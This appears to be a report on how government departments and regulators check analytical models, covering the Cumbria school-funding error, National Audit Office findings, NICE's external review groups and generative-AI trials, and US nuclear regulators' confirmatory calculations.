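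He also matched the amount of checking to the risk. In a chart that the National Audit Office reproduces in its framework, a simple, low-risk model needs little more than version control and testing by its developer. As models become more complex and the decisions more important, they also need peer review, first internal and then external, and finally an audit by outsiders. The West Coast model would have been near the top of this chart, but Laidlaw found no record of any audit.

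The Treasury set up a working group to promote good practice, and in 2015 published the group's guidance as the first AQuA Book. The Treasury also made clear that each department's accounting officer, the official who answers to Parliament for its spending, is responsible for the quality of its models. A progress review that year found that every department had improved its procedures. The review gave evidence that departments had adopted the new arrangements, but did not measure whether their models contained fewer errors.

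### The missing pupils of Cumbria

Every July the Department for Education publishes indicative school allocations for the following year, using the previous year's pupil numbers. It publishes the final allocations in December, when it has the actual numbers. To avoid promising more than it can pay, the department first estimates what its planned funding rates will cost. For each local authority, it multiplies the rate per pupil by the forecast number of pupils, then adds up the results and compares the total with the budget.

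The 2024-25 budget was £59.6 billion. The estimate used a February 2023 forecast that still listed the county of Cumbria. Two new authorities, Cumberland and Westmorland & Furness, were to replace Cumbria on 1 April, and analysts had already updated their R code to look for the new names instead. Wyman (2023) explains in *Independent review to assess the error* that the forecast had no pupils under those names, so the calculation left out every pupil in the area.

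This made the planned rates look 0.62%, or £370 million, cheaper than they were. Ministers agreed the final design in May, and the department published the allocations in July. In October it had to issue lower ones to stay within the budget. Schools and local authorities had the wrong figures to plan with for about three months.

The staff were not careless. Everyone involved knew that the forecast used Cumbria, and the process had worked without error in previous years. Wyman's account, with the department's timeline and internal review findings, shows what they checked.

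| Stage in 2023 | What staff did | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| January: planning | Agreed a plan for checking the formula model | Strict checks on figures that the department would not publish |
| February: pupil forecast | Pointed out that the forecast still used Cumbria | A written specification of the data and its format |
| March: cost estimate | Saw nothing odd in the total number of pupils, because they expected it to fall | A comparison with a known correct total |
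| July: final checks | Built a second version of the formula model, walked through the model, checked whether results looked sensible, held a sign-off panel and reran the cost estimate | A check of the pupil numbers that went into the estimate |

The department applied its strictest checks to the tables it would publish. The cost estimate got less attention because it was an internal calculation, even though it determined whether the published figures were affordable. Later checks, such as running the calculation twice, used the same pupil numbers without testing them, much as a rebuild of the phone-line model would have repeated its figure of 54 calls an hour.

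Wyman does not explain how officials discovered the error. They found it between publication in July and the corrected allocations in October, and the department then carried out an internal review, which Wyman judged thorough and open.

### A reconciliation would have been enough

A simple required check could have compared the number of pupils in the forecast with the number in the cost estimate and stopped the code if they differed. Wyman concluded that such checks would have prevented the error, and that it would almost certainly have come to light if the estimate had received the same scrutiny as the published figures.

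The comparison had to be exact. People who judged whether the total seemed reasonable could be misled, because they expected fewer pupils that year and the total was lower. A reconciliation does not depend on expectations, so it detects a gap of 0.6% as well as one of 60%, and the person who reads the result need not understand the funding formula.

A skilled independent reviewer might also have found the error, especially one who traced each input back to its source. But the department already had capable analysts, and a reviewer who started from the published tables could have missed it as they did. An automated check run every time would have been cheaper and more reliable than another expert. It would have taken only a few lines of code, which an AI system could easily write.

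Deciding where to put such checks takes more thought. Someone had to recognise that an unpublished estimate could put the whole budget at risk. The internal review turned this insight into a general rule: if a critical model depends heavily on an input, the department should treat the production of that input as critical too. Staff can now apply the rule without working it out themselves.

Wyman had help from two specialists, Matt Gurden of the Government Actuary's Department and Alec Waterhouse of the energy department, who had chaired the working group that the Treasury set up after the Macpherson review. He endorsed all ten of the internal review's recommendations and made five of his own for similar work across the department:

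- Examine input data more critically, and build in checks that detect errors.
- Check any information that a critical process relies on as strictly as published figures.
- Review repeated processes regularly and remove unnecessary steps.
- For the most important models, consider a different kind of test as well as a second build, such as working backwards from the outputs to recover the inputs.
- Keep the open culture in which officials admit mistakes, but don't let familiarity make requests between colleagues imprecise.

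Anyone who worked backwards from the cost estimate to the pupil numbers would have caught the error, because they would have found no pupils for Cumberland or for Westmorland & Furness. The internal review's remedy for the imprecise request was a written specification of the data and its format, which could be as simple as an email.

It also proposed a central list of outside changes, such as new council boundaries, that could affect several models at once. Automated code removes some kinds of human error, but it also means that nobody handles the data by hand, when they might notice that Cumbria is missing. The internal review therefore recommended some manual checks as well. The same advice applies to a model that an AI system builds and runs in a few minutes.

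### What the National Audit Office has found

A year before the Cumbria error, the National Audit Office had reported weaknesses in how departments reviewed their most important models. For that 2022 report, which remains its main study of the subject, the office counted 962 business-critical models in 17 departments and looked closely at 12 case studies in four of them, including the Department for Education.

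Departments had signed off all the models in the case studies, but some models did not meet their department's standards for checking. Staff could not always show an agreed statement of what a model was for, and without one a reviewer would have had nothing to validate the model against. A second analyst often checked the work, but usually worked in the same team as the first. This was true of every case study at the Department for Work and Pensions and most of those at the Department for Education and HM Revenue and Customs. In some teams the second analyst also helped to develop or run the model.

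Auditors found errors of £800 million and £45 million in two forecasting models behind one department's 2020-21 accounts. Colleagues in the modelling teams had reviewed the calculations, but nobody outside the teams had independently verified them. The department corrected the figures before it published its accounts. The National Audit Office concluded that an independent review could have found the errors earlier. It did not describe the errors in enough detail to show whether a reviewer would have needed modelling expertise to find them or only to read carefully.

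The National Audit Office's *Audit insights* (2026) reports that its audits of accounts for 2024-25 led to changes of £21.2 billion in the value of assets and liabilities and £11.3 billion in income and spending. Only some of these changes will have come from faulty models, but they show that outside auditors still find large errors after departments have done their own checks.

Departments told the auditors in 2022 that they had trouble finding people with the right skills to review models independently, and that poor documentation made models hard for outsiders to follow. Some officials added that the people who commission models allow too little time and money for checking. The Department for Work and Pensions had eased the shortage by rebuilding some of its models in more widely used software, so that more of its staff had the skills to support them. In other cases, only one analyst was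 fully trained to run a model.

Checking was also uneven when another public body produced the figures. The business department relied on the energy regulator, Ofgem, to estimate how much the department had overpaid through a renewable heating scheme. The department did not review the estimate and was unaware of weaknesses in the sample and the main assumptions, so it could not reliably say how much it had lost. It took more care over COVID-19 loan guarantees, for which the British Business Bank and a contractor built a model that estimated losses of £19.8 billion. The department told the bank what checks it expected and paid the Government Actuary's Department to audit the model.

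## Agencies that test other people's models

The business department could accept Ofgem's estimate without reviewing it because nobody required a review. NICE cannot accept models unchecked, since most of those behind its advice on new drugs come from companies that want to sell the drugs to the health service. It gives each company's working model to an independent group, which alters the model and reports how the results change. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sometimes runs its own software to test a reactor applicant's safety analysis.

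### A small change in a cost-effectiveness model

Suppose patients on standard care live for three years at a quality-of-life weight of 0.6, or 1.8 QALYs, and their care costs £10,000. Patients who get one course of a new drug live for four years at a weight of 0.7, or 2.8 QALYs, and their care costs £40,000.

(£40,000 − £10,000) ÷ (2.8 − 1.8) = £30,000 per QALY gained

Since 2026 NICE has used a threshold range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY for new medicines, so this drug has a good chance. But if the trial lasted only two years, the four years of survival are a projection. If patients really live for three and a half years, the gain falls to 0.65 QALYs and the ratio rises to about £46,000. Taking an eighth off the survival estimate has raised the ratio by more than half, because the ratio depends on the gap between two totals and the gap is much smaller than either total. (Real models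 also discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the further away they are.)

### What a review group does with a company's model

NICE's reviewers are external assessment groups, formerly called evidence review groups. *Clinical similarity in cost-comparison evaluations* describes them as independent academic groups that critique company submissions on NICE's behalf. A group starts with the company's written evidence and model, then sends the company questions. In the appraisal that *Trastuzumab Deruxtecan for Treating HER2-Positive Unresectable or Metastatic Breast Cancer* describes, the reviewers had access to the company's model, which was commercially confidential. They checked whether the company had followed NICE's methods, looked for other evidence or interpretations, and varied key assumptions in the model to see how the results changed. A NICE committee then considers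 the group's report alongside the company's case.

*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) covers 100 appraisals completed between 2009 and 2014. The ERG produced at least one new cost-effectiveness estimate in 93 of them. There were 798 new estimates in total, with a median of seven per report and a maximum of 29.

| What the group did | Example | Share of reports |
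|---|---|---|
| Fixed a clear error | Corrected the share of patients who go on to later drugs | 35% |
| Applied NICE's rules | Discounted once a year, as is usual in Britain | 18% |
| Tried other reasonable assumptions | Gave two groups of patients in remission the same quality of life | 89% |
| Produced its own preferred estimate | Combined several of these changes | 48% |

The review of the cancer drug pemetrexed shows how much the categories can differ in importance. The company estimated a cost of £33,732 per QALY. The group found a small arithmetic error in the company's figures for later treatment, and correcting it added £85, raising the estimate to £33,817. The group's other changes added more than £13,000, bringing the estimate to £47,239.

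Another cancer appraisal had a similar pattern. Fixing an error added £19 per QALY and correcting the discounting added £370. The group also objected that the company had assigned a lower quality of life to patients in remission after a second treatment than to those in remission after the first. Using the same value for both raised the ratio by about 11%, or around £1,750 on the group's figures. Carroll and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases do not show that arithmetic errors are usually harmless, and the simple inflation mistake in the West Coast loan model was enormous.

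### How often the groups find errors, and what follows

*Assessment of technical errors and validation processes in economic models* (Radeva, Hopkin and colleagues, 2020) covers all 41 single-drug appraisals that NICE completed in 2017. All the models had undergone some kind of validation, but only two had no reported errors. Nineteen had one to four, 16 had five to nine, and four had more than ten. Copying errors and faulty logic each made up 29% of the total, and calculation errors another 25%.

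That is far higher than the 35% in the earlier study, but Radeva and colleagues counted errors mentioned anywhere in NICE's published documents, while Carroll and colleagues counted reports in which the group had corrected an error and calculated a new ratio. Many errors are probably too small to be worth recalculating the ratio. In eight of the 41 appraisals, an error was important enough to appear in NICE's final document, and NICE still recommended all eight drugs.

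The groups' other changes affect decisions more. Rivaroxaban prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, and its maker estimated that it cost £18,883 per QALY compared with the older drug warfarin. The review group ran 21 analyses of that comparison, and its preferred estimates went as high as £62,568. In its draft decision, the committee accepted that the true figure might be that high. After the maker did further work, the committee settled on a range from £2,870 to £29,500, which it considered acceptable value. Although the committee did not keep the group's highest figure, the group's analyses had shown how much the first estimate depended on the maker's choices.

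In 33 of the 81 appraisals with a draft decision, the company had claimed a cost below £20,000 per QALY. In its drafts, the committee kept the figure below £20,000 for nine of these and named no preferred or plausible figure for another 20. Carroll and colleagues found that the groups' analyses clearly influenced 72% of draft recommendations and 47% of final ones.

The study measured influence rather than accuracy, and nobody checked whose estimate had come closer to what happened to patients. Some of the researchers also worked at universities that run review groups, but they used a strict test, counting an influence only where NICE's document explicitly cited the group's analysis or its result.

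### NICE's three trials of generative AI

AI could change the work of both the people who build models and the agencies that test them. In October 2025, NICE reported on trials with two specialist firms, Value Analytics Labs and Estima Scientific. Existing research was limited. A search had found 25 studies, 18 of which reported original work, and more than 90% were conference abstracts from 2024 by commercial authors.

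The first trial adapted an American model of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab to Britain. Value Analytics Labs first had its AI tool rebuild the model from a published report. The copy gave a cost of $360,000 per QALY, compared with $236,000 in the original, probably because the two used different basic costs for each age group. The firm judged the copy good enough to continue. With British data, the result was £190,000 to £250,000 per QALY, depending on whether quality of life varied with age. This was higher than the estimates in NICE's draft guidance, and NICE could not work out why from the information available.

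None of this mattered much for lecanemab, since every figure was far above the threshold. But for a drug with a true cost of £25,000 per QALY, an error as large as the one in the copy would produce an estimate of about £38,000 and could reverse the decision. People also had to settle ambiguities that the tool could not. The firm did not measure error rates. NICE wants future trials to record how many hours people spend.

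The second trial used AI to help check a model against a 14-item checklist for finding logical and mathematical errors. NICE calls this model validation, but British government guidance would call it verification. NICE's economists had already applied the checklist to their Excel model of asthma treatment. In the trial, a Python program changed the model's inputs as each item required, and OpenAI's o4-mini compared the new results with the old ones and decided whether the model had passed.

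The AI agreed with the human checker on 12 items. One item did not apply, because the treatment had no side effects to model. The AI failed the model on the remaining item, which sets every quality-of-life weight to zero, because the person who set up the test had forgotten to reset the weights for age and sex. The model passed once someone reset them.

That failure counts in the tool's favour, since it reacted to a result that was wrong. But the asthma model had already passed a human check, and nobody had planted errors in it. The trial therefore shows that the tool can confirm a sound model, but provides almost no evidence of how many faults it would find in a bad one. It also left out tests that modellers commonly use, such as swapping the two treatments' inputs or changing the survival curves, and people had to specify which cells were inputs.

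For the third trial, NICE had wanted AI to rebuild and update its lung cancer model. That model was not yet published, so Estima used one from NICE's guideline on medicines that can cause dependence or withdrawal symptoms, and tested only whether AI could rebuild a model from an outline. Total costs and QALYs differed from the original by 37% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and by 23% with the older Sonnet 3.5, though the conclusion about value for money stayed the same. GPT-4o could not complete the task. The differences were smaller on three simpler models, where Sonnet 3.7 came closest to the originals.

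A person who read the AI's code line by line found three errors, but most of the gap came from assumptions, so reading the code would not have explained the gap or even revealed it. The gap came to light because there was an original model to compare with. A review group assessing a new drug has no original and would have to question each assumption in turn. The tool's own report helps only partly, because it listed assumptions without justifying them. NICE's *Summary of stakeholder engagement* (2025) records that people at a workshop also noticed one major assumption missing from the report.

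These AI systems are now well out of date, and their successors would probably do better. The design of the trials is a more lasting problem. The firms were testing their own tools on a handful of models, and the only direct comparison with a human checker covered a single model that had already passed. NICE proposed a mock appraisal as the next step, in which a human group reviews an AI-assisted submission, or an AI-assisted group reviews an ordinary one. Planting a few realistic errors in the submission would make the mock appraisal a much better test.

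### What NICE asks of companies that use AI

Nineteen principles came out of the trials, the search and three workshops. They are advisory, and many would suit any technology, such as protecting privacy or training staff. NICE's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) best practice principles* (2025) gives the detail, and a few of them bear directly on review:

- People with expertise relevant to each stage should oversee the critical ones, with more oversight where the risk is greater.
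- A company should keep a log of how it used AI, including data sources that it considered and then dropped.
- While the methods are new, it should consider sending a conventional model alongside the AI-assisted one.
- Anyone who tests an AI tool should decide in advance how to measure accuracy, errors and human time, and should compare the tool with typical human error rates as well as with perfection.

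A conventional model built alongside the AI-built one would be a valuable check, but building both removes most of the saving. NICE accepts that agencies would need extra resources to review both. At the workshops, some people worried that this much scrutiny would cancel out the time AI saves, and that there could be too much documentation to handle within the timetable. Others pointed out that AI lets a company try many model structures and submit the one with the most favourable results, which a reviewer would struggle to detect. A log of discarded versions is the obvious solution, but it only works if the company keeps it honestly.

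The workshops also exposed a gap in skills. Of the 46 people who answered a survey beforehand, 54% called themselves experts in health economics, but 74% had little or no familiarity with using generative AI in that field. Participants feared that junior economists who had never built a model would lack the basis to judge one later.

NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* says that companies should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, declare and justify its use, and report what people contributed. They should validate the results and remain accountable for everything they submit. If a more explainable method would do, they should present that first. AI may add to human involvement but should not replace it.

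These rules depend on companies disclosing their use of AI. *Use of AI Methods in NICE Technology Appraisals* examined 90 appraisal reports published between May 2024 and June 2025 and found no mention of AI in any of them. Yet NICE says in its plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, that it believes industry is already using AI in several parts of its assessments. Both may be accurate, because they cover different periods and a finished spreadsheet may not show whether a person or AI wrote its formulas. A group that examines the model's workings relies less on disclosure, because a wrong discount rate has the same effect on the results whether a person or AI entered it.

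NICE intends to publish a fuller framework for AI methods by March 2027, which it expects to replace its current position. It also wants to halve the staff time spent on each piece of guidance by 2030. *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026) sets out a sensible procedure for NICE's own tools. Staff define the measures beforehand, test the tool on data it has not seen, compare it with human work and record the time saved. *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment* (Merchant, Yosef and colleagues, November 2026) reports on NICE's broader project about the next five years. The people consulted for the project favoured starting with low-risk tasks under human oversight, and did not think AI that reasons about evidence was ready for routine use in assessment.

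### The nuclear regulator's own calculations

A company that wants to build a reactor in the United States has to predict how the reactor would behave in an accident, such as a loss of cooling water. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission review that analysis and can also model the accident themselves in a confirmatory calculation, often with the agency's own computer codes. One of these codes, TRACE, simulates how water and steam carry heat through a reactor.

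NRC guidance reserves staff calculations for cases where staff need to confirm the applicant's account of how a system or component would respond, or to check whether the design complies with the rules. The calculations are meant to give staff insight into the applicant's results and more confidence in their own findings. A branch chief should approve the need for each calculation and the reason for it, either that staff could not rely on the application or that a calculation would be more effective. This approval step suggests that the calculations take enough expert time for managers to ration them.

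The agency is now under orders to work faster. According to Power Magazine, it authorised construction of the Natrium reactor in Wyoming in March 2026, after a technical review that took under 18 months and finished nine months ahead of the first estimate. Its chairman called the review rigorous and independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists had already accused the staff of cutting the review short under political pressure, in *NRC’s Rushed Approval of Bill Gates’ Experimental Wyoming Nuclear Reactor* (2025). The speed alone does not settle the dispute, because either better organisation or fewer checks can shorten a review.

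The agency's panel of outside reactor experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), has embraced a presidential order directing it to concentrate on what is new and important for safety in each design. ACRS (2026) argued in March that this focus complements the staff's more detailed review. This is a reasonable way to use scarce experts, as long as the staff's review stays detailed. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), which supports faster and more consistent licensing, warned in July that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independent expertise.

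AI could help staff prepare confirmatory calculations, which would make it easier to keep these calculations in a shorter review. It could equally help applicants produce more analyses for the same staff to check.

### What running a model adds to reading about it

Both agencies do more than review the documents. NICE's groups usually alter the applicant's own model, while a confirmatory calculation uses a separate model.

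| What the reviewer does | What this can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the documents | Weak evidence, unrealistic assumptions, missing alternatives | Formulas that do not match their description, and how much each weakness matters |
| Changes and reruns the applicant's model | The effect of each change, alone and combined | Faults in parts of the structure that the reviewer leaves alone |
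| Runs a separate model | Whether another method gives the same answer | Errors in data or design details that both models use |

The combined effect is hard to judge by reading. In the drug example at the start, shorter survival raised the ratio from £30,000 to about £46,000. Suppose a reviewer also thinks the quality-of-life weight should be 0.65 instead of 0.7. That change alone raises the ratio to £37,500. With both changes, the gain is only 0.475 QALYs and the ratio is about £63,000, compared with about £54,000 if the two increases were simply added together. A real model has dozens of assumptions that interact like this.

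Rerunning a model can also spare an agency pointless disputes. If a doubtful assumption changes the result by only £19 per QALY, the committee can ignore it.

Reviewers sometimes need to do their own modelling because changing the inputs is not enough. *Approaches to modeling treatment sequencing in practice* looked at appraisals in which patients may take several drugs one after another. Review groups often complained that the companies' sequences were too simple. In six appraisals, the groups remodelled the main case or built extra sequences themselves, which they could do only because they had people who could build models.

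AI is already good at reading company submissions. In *Mock EAG-Style Reviews Using Generative AI to Anticipate HTA Critique*, Irfan, Srivastava and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a company's submission for the lung cancer drug lorlatinib. The appraisal was published too late for the system to have seen it in training. GPT-5.4 drafted a critique with 19 issues in under two hours. Twelve matched issues raised by the real review group, which had listed 14, and three were false alarms.

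This result is impressive, but it comes from one appraisal and from the consultancy that built the tool. The system found problems that can be seen in documents, such as immature survival data and a weak comparison between trials. It did not run the company's model, so it could not have found a faulty formula or calculated how much the immature data mattered. *When AI Gets HEOR Wrong*, a November 2026 classification of AI errors in health economics, likewise concludes that the riskiest errors look right to a reader. People catch them by recalculating the result, tracing figures to their sources and running checks specified in advance.

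AI can increasingly run the models as well. *Transforming the Assessment of Uncertainty in Health Economic Models Using Generative AI* (2026) reports a system that tried more than 100 modelling approaches across two case studies. Two health economists judged its work highly accurate. The median review group in the older study produced seven new estimates, so a group with such a tool could explore far more of a model's weak points. A company could use the same tool to look for the most favourable answer. The group would still have to decide which of the 100 approaches were reasonable for the disease, which is the kind of judgement behind the changes that mattered most in the pemetrexed case.

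### Cost, delay and a small pool of reviewers

The system is slow. In 60 of the 81 appraisals with a draft decision, the review group had to do more work before the final decision, while patients waited. The health service can gain from the delay, though. Companies offered a discount after 23 of the drafts, and the recommendation became more favourable in 15 of those cases. An agency that can calculate the ratio itself is in a better position to ask for a lower price.

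Shortening the review also has drawbacks. Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, describe a faster process for medical devices and digital products from the reviewers' side. Their group at the University of Exeter has nine weeks to review the evidence and usually to build a model. It may have to simplify the model's structure, cover a shorter period, or rely on targeted searches and expert opinion. For digital therapy for depression in adults, it could assess cost-effectiveness for only three of seven products. Lovell and colleagues ask that the builders of an existing NICE model brief any group before it adapts the model, which suggests that even expert reviewers find a model hard to take over from its documents alone.

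Few people can do this work. Nine groups covered all of NICE's single-drug appraisals during the period that Carroll and colleagues studied. *Economic Modeling Approaches in Recent NICE HTAs* counted 44 appraisals with economic models in the first half of 2026. If AI lets companies build models faster and send more alternative versions, the same number of reviewers will have more to examine.

NICE could reduce reviewers' workload by reusing models. At present, a different team usually builds a model for each piece of NICE guidance on a disease, which produces inconsistencies. NICE plans shared reference models and standard rules for some diseases. Reviewers would then already know a model's structure and could concentrate on what is new about the drug. But a mistake in a shared model would affect every decision that used it, so these models would need unusually thorough review.

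An agency that relies on an outside group may also not understand the model well enough. Chilcott, Tappenden and colleagues (2010), in *Avoiding and identifying errors in health technology assessment models*, traced errors to a complex network of failures in people's thinking, and recommended against separating validation from the people who make the decision. NICE's process partly addresses this problem because its committees include health economists who can question both the company and the outside group. An agency that received only a one-page verdict from its contractor would be much more likely to have this problem.

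Companies want to hire the same people who are able to review their models. A reviewer who hopes for industry work later has a reason to be lenient, and in a small field almost every reviewer knows the author of the model under review. Excluding anyone who has ever worked for a drug company would remove some of the best reviewers, who know from experience where optimistic assumptions are likely to be. Agencies can instead exclude people with a stake in the particular drug or its competitors, and publish reviewers' other interests. Publishing each change the review group makes to the model, along with its effect, also lets other modellers judge whether the group was too lenient.
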